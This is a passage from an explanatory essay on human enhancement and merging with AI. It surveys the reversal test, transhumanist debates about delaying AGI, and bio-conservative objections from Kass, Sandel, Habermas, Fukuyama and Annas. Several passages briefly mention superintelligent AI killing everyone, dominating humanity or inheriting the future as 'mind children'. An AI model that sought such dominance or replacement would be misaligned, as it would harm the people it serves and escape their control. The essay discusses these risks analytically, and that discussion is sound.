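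Ruth might say that evolution has already found the right balance, because forgetting clears out useless facts and lets grief fade. Bostrom and Ord would answer that evolution shaped our minds for prehistoric life, not for studying medicine, and that it favours having descendants over being happy. She might point to the cost of redesigning schools and exams, but a society would pay it once and keep the benefits. She might also worry about unknown risks. Bostrom and Ord accept that these could justify caution, but only if they outweigh the unknown benefits. Our distant ancestors, for example, couldn't have predicted that greater intelligence would lead to music and novels.

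Ruth's best answer is probably that memory isn't a single quantity. A nurse might want to remember every dangerous combination of drugs but forget the details of an assault. Bostrom himself says that it isn't obvious how much forgetting is desirable. We should therefore apply the test to each kind of memory separately. For painful memories, many people would say that it is better to remember less, which passes the test. But it is very hard to believe that people now forget exactly the right amount of what they are trying to learn.

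Bostrom and Ord add a second version, the double reversal test. Suppose a poison that nobody can remove gets into the water and damages everyone's memory. Doctors offer a permanent treatment that exactly makes up for the damage, and people accept it. Years later the poison disappears by itself, so everyone's memory is about to become better than it ever was. Hardly anyone would put poison back into the water to prevent this. If it is good to end up with a better memory this way, it should also be good to get one directly. A critic could reply that we would refuse because poisoning people repels us, whatever the result. Bostrom and Ord leave room for moral rules of that kind, and claim only that the consequences of the two cases are nearly the same.

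### Whether the benefits cancel out

Some critics think enhancement would be pointless if everyone had it. If 100 people with better memories apply for ten jobs, 90 of them still won't get one. Bostrom and Ord accept this reasoning for height. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and people would need new clothes, cars and doorways.

But better memories would do more than help people compete. Patients would be safer if all doctors remembered more about drugs, even though no doctor would gain an advantage over the others. Similarly, literacy helps people get jobs, but it remains useful when everyone can read. In *Human genetic enhancements*, Bostrom (2003) therefore favours promoting enhancements that are good in themselves or that help other people, and discouraging those that only move someone ahead of others.

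The objection is much more serious for people who want to merge to keep pace with AI, since better AI can cancel their gains. A longer, healthier life would still be worth having even if AI kept improving.

### Small changes and large ones

The reversal test also becomes weaker as the change gets larger, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote. For a small change, reversing the direction roughly reverses the gains and losses. Suppose a slight improvement in rich people's memories would do 5 points of good, but the extra inequality would do 8 points of harm. The improvement would then be worth −3, so a slight worsening of their memories should be worth about +3. Most people wouldn't welcome that, so they probably don't believe the original numbers.

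This reasoning fails for large changes, because the harm may grow faster than the benefit. If an enhancement a hundred times as large brought 500 points of benefit and 5,000 points of harm, it would be a disaster even if a small one was good. Someone can therefore support a 10% better memory and oppose merging with a superintelligence without showing status quo bias. The reversal test is a powerful argument for moderate enhancement, and Agar could accept it while still objecting to radical enhancement.

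This argument also comes closer than the others to showing that humanity ought to pursue enhancement, because it concerns the consequences for everyone. But humanity could use its money and researchers in other ways, so showing that enhancement would do good isn't enough to show that it should be a priority.

### Disagreements about AI

Baily and colleagues want to overcome ageing and cognitive limits, but they also call for urgent work on existential risks (those that could destroy humanity or its future). Advanced AI might help overcome these limits and make the work on existential risks much harder, so transhumanists disagree about whether to build it.

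More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky argued about these questions on a mailing list in the late 1990s and debated them again online in January 2026. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), More stressed the danger of not building AGI, because everyone now alive is dying of ageing and AGI could help prevent that. Yudkowsky, once an enthusiast for superintelligence, argued that building it with today's methods would kill everyone. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules. Other participants preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards.

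A rough calculation shows how More and Yudkowsky could want the same future and still disagree about delaying AGI, because one thinks AI is far more dangerous than the other does. Ageing and age-related diseases kill roughly 40 million people a year, or 0.5% of the world's population. Suppose AGI would end those deaths as soon as it arrived. Counting only people now alive, a year's delay would then be justified if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about half a percentage point (own calculation). AGI probably couldn't end ageing immediately, so the real threshold is likely to be lower.

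Some transhumanists see merging as a defence. If nobody can make a powerful AI share human values, people might be safer enhancing their own minds and developing alongside it. Yudkowsky was sceptical of this in the debate, and the slow progress of implants also counts against it.

Others would rather enhance people first and build superintelligence later. Yudkowsky has argued for halting AI and making people more intelligent by biological means, so that they have a better chance of building it safely. Bostrom and Ord give this order some support in a 2006 paper, where they suggest that more intelligent people could anticipate and prevent threats that we don't yet understand. This plan avoids a race between implants and AI, but only if governments can enforce a halt for long enough, which could mean decades if the enhancement is genetic.

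A third group accepts successors that aren't human at all. The Mindplex article, which sides with what it calls the "hardline pro-AI camp", says that the future belongs to superintelligent AI and that people should think of AIs as their "mind children". More's essay says that transhumanists typically base moral status on a being's qualities, such as its capacity to think and feel, and not on its species. On that view, an AI could have the same moral status as a person. It would then be wrong to mistreat either of them, but equal status wouldn't give the AI a right to replace anyone.

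Accepting successors also means giving up much of the case for merging. Bostrom argues that becoming posthuman could be good for people alive today. If those people died out and AI systems inherited the future, the machines might have wonderful lives, but nobody would have merged with them.

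## The bio-conservative case against merging

Transhumanists disagree about which technologies would improve human life, while bio-conservatives think some of those technologies would make it worse even if they worked perfectly. In *Beyond Therapy*, Leon Kass (2003), a physician who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, discusses the usual worries about enhancement: it may be unsafe, only the rich may get it, and people may feel forced to use it. He takes all three seriously but thinks they miss the main point. He compares people who complain that the poor won't have access to a dehumanising technology to diners who say the food is contaminated and then ask why the portions are so small.

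Kass would object to implants even if they were cheaper, so he needs an argument that something is wrong with enhancement itself. He and others have offered several.

### Kass on repugnance

Kass (1998), in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, discusses human cloning, which had become a real prospect after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep. His argument runs:

1. Some acts, such as eating human flesh or incest between consenting adults, horrify almost everyone.
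2. Nobody can fully explain this horror, but that doesn't make it suspect.
3. In crucial cases, repugnance expresses a wisdom that people can't put into words.
4. Human cloning repels most people in this way, so anyone who wants to allow it must show that they are mistaken.

Kass admits that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that used to repel them. Only 4% of Americans told Gallup pollsters in 1958 that they approved of marriage between black and white people, compared with 94% in 2021. Many who disapproved in 1958 probably felt the kind of revulsion that Kass describes, and examining that feeling couldn't have shown them that it was prejudice.

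Brain implants also make people uneasy. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2022, 56% of Americans thought widespread use of brain chips to improve thinking would be bad for society, and only 13% thought it would be good. Yet about a million people have received cochlear implants, which send sound signals to the hearing nerve, and few people find those repulsive. Unease is a good reason to look for something wrong with a technology, but it doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong.

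### Kass on the worth of a finite life

Kass defends mortality in First Things' *L’Chaim and Its Limits*:

1. Knowing that life will end keeps people interested in what they do and makes them take their time seriously. It also deepens their love of beautiful things, and lets them show courage by risking their lives for something better.
2. People who never aged or died would largely lose these benefits.
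3. Our deepest longings are for wisdom, love or God, and extra years wouldn't satisfy them.
4. So mortality is a blessing, and trying to abolish it distracts people from living well.

Kass concedes that there are exceptions, since someone who wants to understand the world never has enough time and the best friendships might keep growing. But learning and friendship are a large part of what transhumanists want more time for. Kass also asks whether professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25% more games. Perhaps they wouldn't, but a player with twenty extra years could study biology instead.

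He observes that nobody has a principle for deciding how many extra years would be reasonable, and concludes that people who ask for a few more really want to live forever. Without such a principle, it is also hard to defend the present limit of about a hundred years, as the reversal test shows.

Kass is more persuasive about the effects on society. He thinks that most people eventually stop seeing the world in new ways, however healthy they are, and that the young need them to make way. A judge who stayed in office for 150 years could hold back a legal system. Fixed terms would solve that problem, but they wouldn't help people waiting to take over a family business that their parents still ran at 200.

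The argument applies mainly to people who hope to live indefinitely as software. It doesn't apply to most kinds of merger, such as memory implants, because they don't make anyone live longer.

### Kass on unearned abilities

Another of Kass's arguments, from *Beyond Therapy*, applies directly to brain chips:

1. People who improve through study or practice can see how their efforts lead to the result.
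2. A drug or implant acts directly on the brain, so the person plays no part in the change and can't understand it from the inside.
3. The resulting abilities are therefore not fully the person's own.
4. A good life consists in using your own powers, so enhancement of this kind undermines it.

Kass asks whether a person would know physics if computer chips in the brain downloaded a physics textbook. If the chips only supply the right page on request, the person is looking things up very quickly. But if the person can also solve unfamiliar problems and explain the answers, it is hard to deny that they know physics.

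Kass could still object to how they came to know it, but many abilities come without effort. He himself notes that some people are born with perfect pitch or an excellent memory, and nobody thinks their music or learning belongs to someone else. He also accepts drugs that steady a neurosurgeon's hand, because the skill is still the surgeon's.

The argument is much stronger for activities people value for their own sake. A climber who takes a helicopter to the summit has missed the point of climbing, and a songwriter whose implant composes all the songs may have missed the point of songwriting. This gives the songwriter a reason to refuse the implant, but a government would need a further reason to ban it.

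### Sandel on giftedness

The political philosopher Michael Sandel is less worried that enhancement will weaken human agency than that people will try to control too much. Sandel (2002), in *What's Wrong with Enhancement*, imagines a baseball player whose implanted chips let him hit a home run off every pitch in the strike zone. The achievement would belong to the inventor of the chips. Yet Sandel thinks the deeper problem is a "drive to mastery":

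1. Nobody's talents are entirely their own doing, so people should see them partly as gifts.
2. This attitude keeps people humble and helps parents accept children whose qualities they didn't choose.
3. Enhancement treats talents and children as things to design, which weakens the attitude.
4. So enhancement is troubling even when it is safe and fair.

Macmillan's *The Case against Perfection*, which reprints part of a later essay by Sandel, adds an argument about solidarity. Successful people who know they were lucky have a reason to help those who weren't. If people chose their own talents, the rich might think they deserved everything they had and see the poor as unfit rather than unlucky.

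Kass agrees with much of this but points out that nature's gifts include smallpox and Alzheimer's disease. Gratitude doesn't help us decide which gifts to accept and which to fight. The philosopher Bonnie Steinbock, whom Macmillan quotes, suspects that critics of genetic enhancement really object to a certain style of parenting. Parents can be just as controlling without genetic enhancement, for example through piano lessons. Sandel's prediction about solidarity could also be wrong. If everyone knew that a banker's success came from an expensive implant, the banker might find it harder to attribute it entirely to merit.

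Kass thinks we should protect what is good in our "given nature". He argues that turning a man into a cockroach would be dehumanising, and that turning him into more than a man might be too. Bostrom replies (*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, 2005) that human nature also includes dementia and a capacity for murder and torture.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan develops this reply in *Human Nature and Enhancement* (2009). Because human nature contains both good and bad traits, knowing that a trait is part of it doesn't tell us whether to keep the trait. We also have to ask what is good about it. For example, parents' love for their children is worth protecting because it benefits both, and calling it natural adds nothing to that reason. A bio-conservative could answer that human traits depend on each other, so a treatment for aggression might also weaken courage. That may be true in some cases,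 but each case needs evidence.

### Habermas on being designed by someone else

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objects to genetic enhancement in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003) because of what it might do to relations between people:

1. People can live together as free equals only if each of them can see themselves as the author of their own life.
2. Children can question their upbringing and reject it as they grow up, but they can't argue with genes that their parents selected.
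3. Knowing that someone else designed them might restrict their choices and leave them permanently unequal to the designer.
4. So parents shouldn't enhance their children's genes, though they may prevent serious diseases, because the child would presumably agree.

Bostrom replies that a child with selected genes has as much choice as one whose genes came from chance. Better health and a wider range of talents usually open up more possible lives than they close off. He also recalls that people in the 1970s wrongly predicted that children conceived through in vitro fertilisation would suffer severe psychological damage when they learned about it.

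This is a good reply to a general ban, but it is less reassuring when parents have a particular life in mind for their child. Kass gives the example of musicians who select a child with genes for perfect pitch. The child could still become a dentist, but the parents might make that harder than if they had left the child's genes to chance.

### Fukuyama on Factor X

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama is most concerned about equal rights. Bostrom (2004), in *Transhumanism*, reports that when a magazine asked Fukuyama which idea posed the greatest threat to humanity's welfare, he chose transhumanism. His argument runs:

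1. People have equal rights because they all share an essential human quality, which he calls "Factor X".
2. Factor X consists of reason, moral choice, language and a broad range of emotions, according to The Christian Century.
3. Biotechnology could change these capacities in some people and not in others.
4. The two groups would no longer be equal by nature, and equal rights would lose their basis.

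In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Francis Fukuyama describes American history as a long struggle by black people, women and others to win full political rights. He warns that genetic engineering could undo what they achieved.

Bostrom draws the opposite lesson from the same history. Western societies gave full moral status to women, non-white people and men without property, and nobody else had to lose it, so they could do the same for posthumans. Buchanan adds that moral status may work like a threshold. A fifty-year-old usually knows more about politics than a twenty-year-old, but each gets one vote because both are old enough. Similarly, people who can reason and take responsibility for their actions may all have full moral status, even if some become much better at both.

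That is a good answer to the claim that equal rights would lose their basis, but enhanced people might not accept it. Aristocrats and slave owners claimed to be naturally superior on far weaker evidence than a real hundredfold difference in ability would provide.

As a remedy, Fukuyama wants to steer technology towards treating illness and away from redesigning people (*Our Posthuman Future*, 2002). Kass doubts that this distinction can be maintained. Doctors might give growth hormone to a child with a genetic form of dwarfism but refuse it to an equally short child without one. And if the shortest children reached average height, children who used to be average would become the short ones and could ask for the same treatment.

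### Annas on conflict between humans and posthumans

Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, call for an international treaty against human cloning and inheritable genetic changes. George Annas and his colleagues fear what would happen if two human species had to share the planet:

1. Inheritable changes could create a new, posthuman species.
2. Posthumans would probably see ordinary people as inferior, and might enslave or kill them.
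3. Ordinary people might see this coming and attack first.
4. The changes therefore carry a predictable risk of genocide, and governments should treat them as crimes against humanity.

Bostrom thinks enhanced people would differ from each other in many ways and overlap with everyone else, so there might never be two clear sides. He also points out that the tallest 90% of the population could already gang up on the shortest 10% but don't, partly because laws and institutions prevent it.

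The comparison with height is reasonable for modest enhancements, since police and courts can restrain people who are a little cleverer than average. It fails if a few people become so capable that no institution can restrain them. Bostrom accepts that this would be different, and in 2005 he suggested that superintelligent machines might bring it about within a few decades. Because AI is improving so much faster than brain implants, Annas's fear now applies more to whoever controls the most powerful AI than to anyone with an implant.

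### From a child's genes to an adult's implant

Habermas's arguments, and most of Sandel's, concern choices that parents make for their children, while Annas's concern changes that children inherit. Adults who get implants aren't designing anyone else, and their children don't inherit the implants, so no new species appears. Much of the bio-conservative case therefore doesn't apply to such adults, although it would apply if parents had enhancing implants put into their children.

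Habermas's worry could also apply to implants. Suppose Nadia chooses a memory implant, and five years later the manufacturer sends out an update that makes painful memories harder to recall. She agreed to the implant, but the company has now changed how she sees her own past, and she may not notice. Kass makes a related point about technology in general. People can usually see how a telephone affects them and stop using it, but they can't step back in the same way from something that works directly on their minds.

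Fukuyama's worry about equality and Sandel's about solidarity also apply to merging, since they concern how people with greater abilities would treat everyone else. They are weak objections to an implant that improves memory by 10%, but much stronger ones to a merger that makes a few people vastly more capable than the rest. Kass's argument about unearned abilities applies unchanged, because he was already discussing adults who choose for themselves.

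### Objections that don't depend on human nature

Someone can reject every one of these arguments and still oppose merging, for the kinds of reasons that Kass set aside.

The first objection is unequal access. If an implant helped people earn more, early buyers could use the extra money to buy the next model and get further ahead. Implant prices might fall as mobile phone prices did, but brain surgery needs surgeons and operating theatres, which don't get cheaper as quickly as electronics.

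People may also lose any real choice about having an implant. Kass warns that what is allowed and widely used may become compulsory. If all the other linemen in American football take steroids, a player who refuses risks serious injury. Employers could put similar pressure on people like Marta, the translator who would lose her living if she refused an implant. Soldiers would have even less choice, because an army can punish them for disobeying orders. In 2018 the American military research agency DARPA announced a programme to develop non-surgical brain interfaces for able-bodied service members.

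Users also depend on the company that makes the device. The Argus II, an artificial retina made by the American company Second Sight, let more than 350 blind people see patterns of light and dark. The company stopped making it in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020. A 2022 investigation by the magazine IEEE Spectrum found that users could no longer rely on the company for repairs or replacement parts. One user, Ross Doerr, couldn't get the company's advice when his doctors wanted to scan his brain.

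Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, had an implant that warned her when a seizure was likely, so she could take medication in time. When the manufacturer, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she had to have the device removed, although she and her husband had tried to buy it. She felt that it had become part of her, and she grieved for it. If someone used an implant for much of their memory or reasoning, the manufacturer's bankruptcy could harm them as much as a brain injury.

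Privacy is a further problem, because an implant that reads brain activity gives its maker data that the user can't easily inspect. Today's devices mostly record attempts to move or speak, which reveal fairly little about a person's opinions. Better devices might reveal what someone finds attractive or frightening, which an employer or insurer could use.

Governments could deal with many of these problems without banning enhancement. For example, they could make manufacturers pay into a fund that keeps abandoned implants working, or forbid employers from asking for brain data. Until such protections exist, even someone who sees nothing wrong with merging in principle can reasonably refuse a permanent implant.

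### Religious positions

The Catholic Church has taken a position close to the bio-conservatives'. In January 2025, two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a document on artificial and human intelligence. It treats intelligence as belonging to the whole person, body and soul, and recommends using AI to complement human intelligence without replacing it. It also mentions the fear that superintelligence and greatly extended lives could "eclipse the human person".

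Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching published on 25 May 2026, is about AI (CBCEW's *Magnifica humanitas* (2026)). The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas* places the letter in a recent trend of Church warnings about transhumanism. The Pope wants to "disarm" AI, by which he means preventing it from dominating humanity, freeing it from monopolies and opening it to public debate. He insists that neither he nor the Church opposes technological progress. People can share his concern about monopolies whatever they think about human nature.

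Other believers are more welcoming. In *On the Magnificence of Humanity*, christiantranshumanism responds to the encyclical by praising its pastoral approach and focusing on what new technologies will do for the people who have least. Kass, who is Jewish, reports in First Things that Jewish commentators on medical ethics nearly always favour longer life and medical progress. At a meeting in 2000, a professor from a leading rabbinical seminary told him that Judaism would only welcome the pursuit of immortality through medicine.

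### What the law restricts

Governments have begun to regulate neurotechnology, which covers devices that read or change brain activity. So far they have mainly protected its users.

| Rule | Main effect | Does it ban enhancing implants for adults? |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitutional amendment (2021) | Requires the law to protect brain activity and the data that comes from it | No |
| Colorado and California (2024), Montana and Connecticut (2025) | Extend state privacy laws to data from the nervous system | No |
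| UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology (2025) | Asks member states to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought | No |

Chile's Supreme Court applied the amendment in 2023. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for it, had bought a brain-recording headset from the American company Emotiv. The court ordered the company to delete his data.

The American laws differ in strength. In Colorado, companies generally need consent before they use sensitive data, whereas Californians have to tell a company to limit its use of that data. But Colorado's law covers brain data only when a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify people.

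UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, comes closest to opposing some forms of enhancement. It advises against non-medical uses of neurotechnology by children and young people, whose brains are still developing, and warns against using it to monitor employees' productivity. Its recommendation isn't legally binding.

Bio-conservatives have had more success in restricting genetic changes. Countries that have ratified the Council of Europe's 1997 Oviedo Convention may allow changes to a person's genes only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and must forbid any change that aims to alter the genes of the person's descendants. No comparable treaty covers implants.

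Even if an adult wanted an enhancing implant, ordinary safety rules would still apply. American law counts a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to affect how the body works, even if the user is healthy. A company making a memory implant would therefore have to convince regulators that a better memory was worth the risks of brain surgery.
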